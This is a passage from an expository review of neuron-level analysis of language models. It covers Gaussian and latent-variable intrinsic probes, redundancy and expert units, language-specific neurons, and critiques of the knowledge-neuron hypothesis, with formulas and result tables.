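Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining by changing the kind of probe. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present, they modelled the activation vectors $h$ of the words with that value as a multivariate Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule turns these into a classifier:

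$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

If a vector has a Gaussian distribution, any selection of its coordinates does too, and its parameters are already in $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$. Suppose the past-tense vectors of a three-neuron model have

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 2 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

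To get the distribution of neurons 1 and 3, we delete the second entry of $\mu$ and the second row and column of $\Sigma$, which leaves a mean of (1, 2) and a covariance matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Doing the same for the present tense gives a two-neuron probe with no further training. The greedy search still compares tens of thousands of sets, but each comparison needs only a little arithmetic.

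An ordinary linear probe doesn't allow this. If two identical neurons each have a weight of 1, deleting one should double the weight of the other, but the probe has to be retrained to get the new weight.

Each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, often from fewer words than there are neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combined the data with a weak prior, which keeps the estimate usable when data are scarce.

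They applied the probe to grammatical properties in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Accuracy turned out to be a poor yardstick. On Latin the probe scored just over 65%, which is also the average score for always guessing the most common value. They relied instead on normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a property that the probe removes:

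$$\text{NMI} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } -\log_2 p(\text{correct value})}{H}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty without the probe, 1 bit if singular and plural are equally common. A probe that always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.85.

With the best two neurons, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's average. With 50 neurons, the gap shrank to 0.053. Adding more neurons brought little improvement beyond roughly 10 in fastText and 35 in BERT. In the Indic languages, however, BERT already did better with two neurons.

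In BERT, about 35 neurons, or 5% of one layer, are usually enough to predict a grammatical property. The other 95% may also contain the information. The neurons' own axes may not matter much either, since de Varda and colleagues later found that random rotations of the layer output fit linguistic properties almost as well. A comparison with rotated axes would show how many random directions are needed to predict a property as well as 35 neurons do.

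The Gaussian assumption can make the search miss informative neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that it had missed two fastText neurons that together separate singular from plural in Portuguese, but whose values do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The estimated information also started to fall after a certain number of neurons, although adding neurons can never reduce the true information, so the researchers reported the best estimate for any subset of the chosen neurons. The levelling-off at 35 neurons may therefore partly reflect the limits of the probe.

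### Training a probe to cope with missing neurons

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They trained a single linear probe on many random subsets of neurons, setting the rest to zero, so that its weights would work reasonably well for any subset. The subset $C$ is the latent variable, and training maximises a lower bound on the probe's log-likelihood, which for each word is

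$$\mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\big[\log p(v, C \mid h)\big] + H(q)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution from which the subsets are sampled. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the entropy $H(q)$ rewards variety among the subsets. Training adjusts $q$ as well as the probe, so the subsets include useful neurons more often.

They tried two forms of $q$. In Poisson sampling, neuron $d$ has a learned weight $w_d$ and enters the subset with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$, independently of the others. Conditional Poisson sampling first picks the subset's size, with every size equally likely, and then picks the neurons, so the probe is trained on small subsets as often as on large ones.

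They tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and property in multilingual BERT. The scores are the average NMI on random subsets of neurons.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | 250 neurons | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Linear, trained on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | −1,067 |

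The huge negative scores come from confident mistakes. Suppose a probe is right and nearly certain on 90% of words, but gives the correct value a probability of 0.0001 on the rest. Its accuracy is 90%, but its NMI is about −0.33. The Gaussian probe could therefore score very badly on NMI and still tend to have higher accuracy than the new probes. With only ten neurons, it also matched the conditional Poisson probe on NMI in half of the comparisons. The new method is thus a clear improvement for larger sets of neurons, but a less clear one for finding the best few.

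For six of the combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe for every subset of neurons, the compute-heavy procedure that these methods replace. The retrained probes averaged 0.36 on 50 random neurons and 0.70 on 250, against 0.81 on all 768. A random third of the layer therefore holds most of the information about these properties, though a much smaller set of well-chosen neurons would too.

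### How many neurons each task needs

Durrani and colleagues searched all the layers of a model at once. They used Linguistic Correlation Analysis to rank the neurons of BERT, XLNet, the recurrent network ELMo, and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. They then retrained a probe on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until it came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a probe trained on all the neurons.

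The four tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking and CCG supertagging. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label for its role in the sentence's structure, which comes close to parsing the sentence.

| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
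| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax needs more neurons than word-level properties do, but the counts depend heavily on how much loss in performance they allow. With a loss of about two points, BERT needed 250 neurons for parts of speech and 698 for CCG supertagging, less than half as many as before.

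They also ran the control task with random labels for all four tasks. For semantic tags in BERT, the probe scored only 5.8 points above its control when it used all neurons, but 27.2 points above when it used the top 400. For CCG supertagging, the margin was still only 15.1 points with the top 1,500 neurons, so much of that probe's score may come from memorising words.

The ranking is also less informative for syntax. Without retraining, T-ELMo's top 20% of neurons scored 71.3% on CCG supertagging, a random 20% scored 68.2% and the bottom 20% scored 67.1%. In BERT, the top 20% scored four points higher than a random 20%. It makes little sense to call the top neurons the syntax neurons if they are barely better than random ones.

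In most models the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags were in the lower layers, and those for CCG supertagging were near the output, but in BERT the top neurons for every task were spread over all layers. Each top neuron in XLNet tended to be used for fewer labels than in the other models, which shared neurons between labels. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this specialisation could make XLNet's behaviour easier to predict, because neurons for a given property are easier to isolate.

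### Redundancy in BERT and XLNet

If neighbouring layers hold copies of the same information, ranking neurons from all layers at once can give a false impression of where that information is. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured this redundancy in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They ran BERT and XLNet over about 44,000 words, computed the correlation $r$ between every pair of neurons, and grouped neurons by the distance $1 - |r|$. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained probes on these neurons.

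They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering average accuracy across eleven tasks. They call the discarded neurons redundant, but the setting that gave these figures let neurons share a group at an average distance of 0.7, which is a correlation of only 0.3. At that correlation, one neuron accounts for 9% of another's variance, so the result shows that probes can do without most neurons but doesn't show that most neurons are copies.

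At a stricter setting, where neurons in a group had correlations of about 0.7 or more, around 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. Correlated neurons in neighbouring layers are expected, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. This overlap also means that when a ranking favours layer 3 over layer 4, the difference in information may be small.

Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept 97% of the full probe's performance on a task. In BERT this took 290 neurons for parts of speech, 330 for CCG supertagging and 750 for chunking. At this threshold, CCG supertagging, the task closest to full parsing, no longer needed the most neurons.

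Some sentence classification tasks needed far fewer neurons. Thirty were enough to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and ten were enough to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For these tasks, however, the researchers had first fine-tuned the model, and they took the neurons from the vector that fine-tuning prepares for classification. Fine-tuning had already concentrated the relevant information in that vector, so the small numbers are weak evidence of how the original BERT represents sentiment.

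Most of the practical gain came from dropping layers, which made BERT 2.8 times faster on average on the word-level tasks. Dropping neurons only shrinks the classifier at the end, because the layers below still have to compute every neuron. For parts of speech, the embeddings and the first two layers were nearly enough, so the rest of the model did not need to run. This cut the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. A final selection of 300 neurons scored 93.9%, compared with 95.2% for all 9,984.

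### Expert units

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Apple researchers Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) tested neurons for word meanings rather than grammar. Instead of training a probe, they treated each neuron as a classifier. They collected 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and as many that do not. For each neuron, they ranked the sentences by its highest activation on any token and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. They called neurons with a very high average precision the concept's "expert units".

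They examined the outputs of four linear layers in every transformer block, which together have 414,720 neurons in GPT-2 large and 221,184 in RoBERTa large, a model similar to BERT. The layers that expand the vector, especially the one in the feed-forward block, had many more experts than the layers that shrink it back. In RoBERTa, the median concept had seven experts with an average precision of at least 0.95.

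Most of the concepts were easy to detect, however. For 1,344 of them, the positive sentences all contained a certain word in a certain sense, and the negative sentences did not contain the word at all. A neuron that responds to the word "chair" would count as an expert on that concept. The other 297 concepts are a better test because both sets of sentences contain the same word and only its meaning differs, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race. RoBERTa had no good expert for many of these, and only 15 had one that reached 0.985.

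Some evidence suggests that the neurons also reflect meaning. Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for different concepts. Excluding concepts that contrast two senses of a word, the neurons for "chair" as furniture overlapped most with those for "table", "bed" and "cup". The neurons for "chair" as a professor's position overlapped most with those for "fellow" and "director".

They also report that models with more expert units do better on standard language benchmarks ($r^2 = 0.833$ on average). But most of these correlations were calculated from five models, and they chose the threshold for counting an expert to maximize the correlation.

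To test whether the experts affect the output, they fixed the top neurons for a concept at their typical values for sentences with that concept while GPT-2 large continued "Once upon a time". With 60 of the bird experts fixed, the text mentioned house sparrows. With 200 fixed, or 0.048% of the model's neurons, it degenerated into repeating "bird bird bird". A small group of neurons can therefore clearly change what the model writes, but the evidence consists of sample texts. A follow-up, *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), measured the effect and reports that fixing the experts made the concept more probable in the output than fixing any other set of neurons. It also reports that the method could balance how often the model wrote about men and women with less damage to fluency than two rival methods.

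### Do languages share neurons?

Multilingual models such as multilingual BERT can often learn a task in one language and perform it in another. One explanation is that they use the same neurons for, say, the plural in every language. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues tested this in 43 languages in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), using the Poisson version of the latent-variable probe. For each language and grammatical category, they found the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words.

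On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 neurons (20%). Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 768 would share about three. The paper also reports the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
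| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Over all 14 categories, that comes to about 14% of the pairs in multilingual BERT, 30% in XLM-R base and 42% in XLM-R large. The evidence for shared neurons is therefore good for number but weak for most other categories. Related languages shared more neurons than unrelated ones, and languages with more training data shared more than those with less. Categories with many possible values generally had less overlap.

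Stańczak and colleagues suggest that shared neurons explain why skills transfer between languages. Their evidence is indirect, because language pairs that share neurons also tend to transfer well, but the researchers did not change any neurons to see whether transfer suffered. The link between shared neurons and language families may not be general. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work in which similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons in BLOOM, a large multilingual model.

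### Neurons that respond to one language

Later work on large language models looked for neurons that separate the languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, studied feed-forward neurons in LLaMA-2, BLOOM and other models. They fed each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. For every neuron, they scaled these frequencies to add up to 1 across the languages and computed the entropy, a score they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE):

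$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \log p'_k$$

where $p'_k$ is the scaled frequency for language $k$. Suppose there are three languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of Spanish and English ones has scaled frequencies of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and a LAPE of 0.37. A neuron active on 60%, 50% and 50% of tokens scores 1.095, just below the maximum of 1.099. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required a high activation frequency in at least one language, because a neuron active on 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% of tokens would otherwise score as well as the first neuron.

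In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons. English had only 836 and the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000 each, with some neurons counted for more than one language. The neurons were concentrated at the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. A parallel study, *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), also found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate the input into a shared representation and the last layers turn it back into words of a particular language.

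They then set the neurons of one language to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
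| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowered the model's score in that language the most, and zeroing random neurons made little difference. But zeroing one language's neurons could also lower the score in another. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.22 points, about four-fifths as much as zeroing the Spanish neurons did. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and zeroing either language's neurons affected the score in the other. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's ability in a language is predominantly due to this small set of neurons. Their experiment shows only that the model needs these neurons to answer well, and it may need many others too.

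LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised each language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The quality of the answers stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### Does changing these neurons improve a model's abilities?

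Tang and colleagues hoped that the neurons could help carry knowledge from widely used languages to others. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in another language with that language's neurons set to their average value, a high value, a low value or zero.

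One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Setting the neurons to their average value changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Mistral's accuracy in Hindi fell from 76.1% to 69.8%. On XQuAD, a question-answering task, the same change cut Llama's share of exactly correct answers in Chinese from 56% to 10%. Training only the language-specific neurons did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

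Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting these neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, even though it makes the model worse at predicting text. This is true for XNLI, where Llama lost at most 1.5 points, but on XQuAD, zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE reduced Llama's exactly correct answers from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. So the neurons matter for some tasks, but setting them to a fixed value doesn't give the model abilities it lacked. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons also have other functions, which a fixed value disrupts.

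It was also unclear whether the neurons respond to a language itself or to its written form. French and Spanish share an alphabet and many words, and Chinese and Japanese share characters, so a neuron could tell languages apart by their spelling. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts in languages such as Hindi and Chinese in the Latin alphabet and ran LAPE again. If the neurons tracked the language itself, LAPE should have selected the same ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the overlap with the English neurons was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less. Even romanized Hindi gave largely different neurons with and without accents on the letters.

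"Hindi neurons" are therefore mostly neurons for Hindi in its usual script. This fits their position in the first and last layers, closest to the written tokens. Verma and colleagues also found that the model's output depended most on units that stayed the same when the surface of the text changed. These are not the units that best distinguish languages by grammar.

LAPE also misses differences in activation strength, because it records only whether an activation is above zero. A neuron that is always positive but twice as strong in French as in Spanish looks the same in both languages. Tang and colleagues tried a version based on average activations, but zeroing the neurons it chose did more damage to other languages. Zero may also be an unnatural value for a neuron that is always positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces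 the activations of the source language's neurons with a language-neutral baseline rather than zero, while giving the target language's neurons their usual values.

As with sentiment, researchers can also control a model's output language with a direction that involves many neurons at once, without choosing individual neurons. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the single direction in a layer's output that best separates two languages, and added a multiple of it to that output while the model wrote. In one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, this raised the share of Chinese characters in the answers to English prompts from almost nothing to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same length raised it to 2.7%. The method worked in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, although the best layers differed between models and language pairs, and adding a large multiple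 in the last layers often made the text repetitive.

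## Neurons said to store facts, from 2021

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that store individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. A probe for plural number can learn from thousands of labelled nouns, but a single fact doesn't provide enough examples to train one. They therefore used the model's output, where a fact can be tested by checking whether BERT ranks "Dublin" first when given "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer, a score known as an attribution, and called the highest-scoring neurons "knowledge neurons".

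### Feed-forward blocks as memories

They started from a 2020 proposal by Geva and colleagues that a feed-forward block works like a memory with keys and values. Without its bias terms, the block's formula can be rewritten neuron by neuron as

$$\text{FFN}(h)=\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i=\text{GELU}(h\cdot k_i)$$

where $h$ is the vector of one token, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $k_i$ is a column of the first weight matrix (the key) and $v_i$ is a row of the second (the value). The better $h$ matches a key, the more of its value the block adds. Dai and colleagues hypothesised that facts are stored in these memories and that a few neurons express each fact. They examined only the feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the missing word.

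The score of a neuron with activation $\bar w$ is

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $P(\alpha\bar w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to $\alpha$ times its usual activation. This is an adaptation of integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. In practice, they added up the gradient at 20 steps between zero and the usual activation.

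The gradient at the usual activation is simpler to compute, but it misses a neuron's effect when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and a neuron's activation, which is 2. Small changes in the activation have no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though zeroing the neuron would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The integral includes activations from 0 to 1, where the output rises, so it gives the neuron a score of 1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan had already made this argument in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which extended integrated gradients to hidden units.

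If only one neuron changes, as in the formula, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the drop in probability when that neuron is zeroed, so the score is the same as in single-neuron ablation. Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which suggests that they scaled many neurons together to save time. In that case, a neuron's score also depends on the values of the other neurons.

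### From "The capital of Ireland is" to two neurons

A neuron might score highly because of the wording of the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used a dataset with about nine phrasings for each of 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth". For each phrasing of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only the neurons that most of the phrasings shared, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, but since the procedure was adjusted to produce a small number, this is little evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

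For Ireland's capital, two neurons remained, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin, masked "Dublin", and recorded the two neurons' average activation. It was 6.36 for a text that described Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 for a text with the phrase "Dublin experience", so the neurons do more than respond to the two names. But they might respond to any sentence about a capital, since only the first text mentions one. Texts about the capital of France would have helped to settle this. Across the dataset, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of a fact's neurons seem to be tied to its relation.

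Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone for comparison, zeroing or doubling their activations changed the probability by less than 2%.

The 29% drop is less impressive than it looks, because the method selects neurons whose removal should lower the probability of the answer, and the test then removes those same neurons. The baseline was also easy to beat, because Dhamdhere and colleagues had found almost no correlation (0.07) between a unit's activation and the effect of ablating it in an image network. A 29% drop takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the answer may well still be the most probable one.

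### Editing a fact

To change the answer from Dublin to, say, Oslo, Dai and colleagues edited the value vectors of the selected neurons:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_{\text{Dublin}} + 8\,e_{\text{Oslo}}$$

where $e$ is a word's embedding. They skipped neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, to protect the other capitals. Whenever an edited neuron is active, it now pushes the output towards "Oslo".

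They tried this on ten facts for each relation. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. But a value vector affects the output in proportion to its neuron's activation, and a random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt. A fairer comparison would edit random neurons that are as active as the chosen ones. The edit also writes the new answer directly into the weights, so its success doesn't show that the old answer was stored there.

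Dai and colleagues measured the side effects of editing knowledge neurons by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the right words less probability. The edits raised perplexity by 8.4 on facts with the same relation, less than the 10.1 for random neurons, but by 7.2 on other facts, more than the 4.3 for random neurons.

They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Zeroing the neurons for place of birth raised BERT's perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996 and hardly changed it on other relations. But a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the right birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so there was little knowledge to erase. Of the four relations they tried, BERT was best at citizenship, where perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

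### The same method applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". These pairs are easier to test than facts because each has exactly one wrong answer, while a fact has endless possible wrong answers.

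In BERT, the search led to one neuron for plural determiners ("these", "those") and one for singular determiners ("this", "that"). Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both", and made most singular ones more likely. By this measure, grammatical number is about as localised as a fact, and its neurons are in the same top layers. The search was not fully automatic. Niu and colleagues excluded another neuron, which appeared for about 90% of the noun pairs with "this" or "that", because zeroing it did not affect number consistently.

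The edits rarely changed BERT's choice between the two forms.

| Set of sentence pairs | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Regular nouns with an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Irregular nouns with an adjective | 97.4% | 95.4% |

Large changes in probability can leave the model's answer unchanged. Editing the neurons roughly quadrupled the probability of "this" and more than halved that of "these". If "these" starts out 100 times as likely as "this", it is still about 11 times as likely afterwards.

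Niu and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who tested the same editing method on facts in larger models. In three of the four tests, the edited model gave the new answer in 11% to 48% of cases. In the fourth, on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it did so in only 1.66%.

### Why Niu and colleagues reject the word "knowledge"

Their first reason is that the selected neurons shift probabilities while the rest of the network still determines the answer. A second is that the neurons seem to track which words occur together. For example, zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. This example is ambiguous because "scattered" usually describes more than one thing, so zeroing a neuron that tracked the *idea* of plurality would have the same effect.

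Their third reason concerns ROME, an editing method published by Meng and colleagues in 2022 that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block in the middle layers. ROME almost always produces the new answer to the edited prompt (at least 96% of the time in their tests), so it avoids the weakness of editing single neurons. But Niu and colleagues argue that knowledge should survive rewording, so a model that answers that a dentist treats a toothache should also answer that a dentist treats tooth pain. After ROME changed "dentist" to "lawyer" for toothache, GPT-2 XL still answered "dentist" for tooth pain. In a larger test, they changed a person's field, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model now called that person a linguist. GPT-2 XL did so 52% of the time and LLaMA-2 7B did so 58% of the time.

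They also tested whether an edit works in reverse. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Reversed prompts succeeded about a quarter of the time in GPT-2 XL and a third in LLaMA-2. This test seems too strict, since Rome is also the capital of Italy and the edit didn't remove that fact. More generally, an edit may fail on some phrasings even if the model stored the original fact in a way that supports many, because the edit may have overwritten only one route to it. That would still count against the claim that a fact is stored in one small place.

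Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which don't correspond to facts or rules of grammar. Their own lists of neurons support this mismatch. In LLaMA-2 7B, neuron 5279 of layer 30 was selected for singular nouns after a determiner, for masculine pronouns and for *plural* verbs.

### Replies from researchers who kept the idea

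Some researchers kept the idea of knowledge neurons but stopped tying each fact to a single set of them. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) reported "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning that different neurons can store the same fact. They regard this as useful because it makes the model's knowledge of the fact more robust. It could also explain why zeroing one set of neurons leaves most of the answer's probability intact.

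In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that many facts have no fixed set of neurons. They proposed that the neurons depend on the query and that attention helps select them. *Knowledge Localization* reports that an editing method based on this idea was 8% and 9% better than two alternatives at erasing facts from LLaMA3-8B. This supports the method more than the original hypothesis. Dai and colleagues had assumed that different phrasings of a fact share its true neurons, and used that assumption to filter candidate neurons. If the neurons change with the query, the filter keeps only those the phrasings happen to share, and "the neurons for this fact" no longer refers to a definite set.

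### Influence without storage

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, objects that attribution finds neurons that influence the output, which need not store anything. Balogh ran the attribution method on the last layer of GPT-2 small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whatever the fact. Three of the eight (1611, 2044 and 2910) belong to a group that fires together and pushes the output towards common words such as "the" and "in". Niu and colleagues' search of GPT-2 had picked out the same three for masculine pronouns.

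Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, although zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower it. The top 20 may have included neurons with large negative scores, or zeroing 20 at once may have a different effect from zeroing one. The test covers only one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Still, it shows that a high attribution score alone is poor evidence that a neuron stores a fact.

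The attribution method is still used. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to select neurons tied to a model's knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them. For that purpose, it may be enough that the neurons influence the model's output.

### Tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They took 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is German", and another 2,000 for Qwen3 8B. They passed the name through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers activations from a different name, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

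The shortest route they found used about five layers on average in Llama and seven in Qwen. When they let routes end later in the network, they found a second route for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. They call the view that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They tested whole layers, including attention, rather than single neurons, and they caution that the model may never normally use the second route. But if a fact needs several layers, four neurons near the output can hardly account for it alone.

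The best recent evidence for single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who looked for neurons tied to a person, place or thing instead of a fact. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and scored each feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name by

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

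where $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its usual range. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 names, far from the top layers where Dai and colleagues had found theirs.

Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's score on facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The test is harsher than setting the activation to zero, because a negative multiple reverses the neuron's usual output instead of only removing it.

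Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the names, and switched on one name's neurons. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another name's neurons. Switching on one neuron worked almost as well as switching on several. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

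They suggest that these neurons represent identity rather than spelling, because misspelling Obama or writing Paris in another script usually led to the same neuron as the usual spelling. In their full list, however, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, so at least some of the neurons may respond to the last word of a name.

The result also depends heavily on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only five of those could restore the answers. In OLMo-7B, 23 of the 37 neurons that passed could restore them.

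Changing a few selected neurons can change the probability of an answer, and sometimes the answer itself, as originally claimed, but the claim that those neurons store the fact has not held up. Facts may still be stored in the feed-forward weights as a whole. Yona and colleagues' neurons are consistent with this, since they seem to give access to many facts about one name, which later layers then retrieve. Hochman and colleagues suggest that if recalling a fact takes several necessary steps, an edit at any one of them can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored.

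## The survey that set neuron analysis apart, 2021 to 2022

By 2021, researchers had developed many ways to study single neurons. Sajjad and two colleagues at QCRI, who had developed some of these methods themselves, reviewed them in a survey posted in August 2021 and published in revised form in 2022. They treated the study of single neurons as a research area of its own, which they called neuron analysis.

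### What a representation holds, and how it is arranged

Sajjad and colleagues distinguish neuron analysis from representation analysis, which examines what knowledge a network's representations contain. Neuron analysis examines how that knowledge is structured, that is, which neurons encode a property, how many do, and whether this differs between architectures. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction in 2020, when they separated intrinsic from extrinsic probing.

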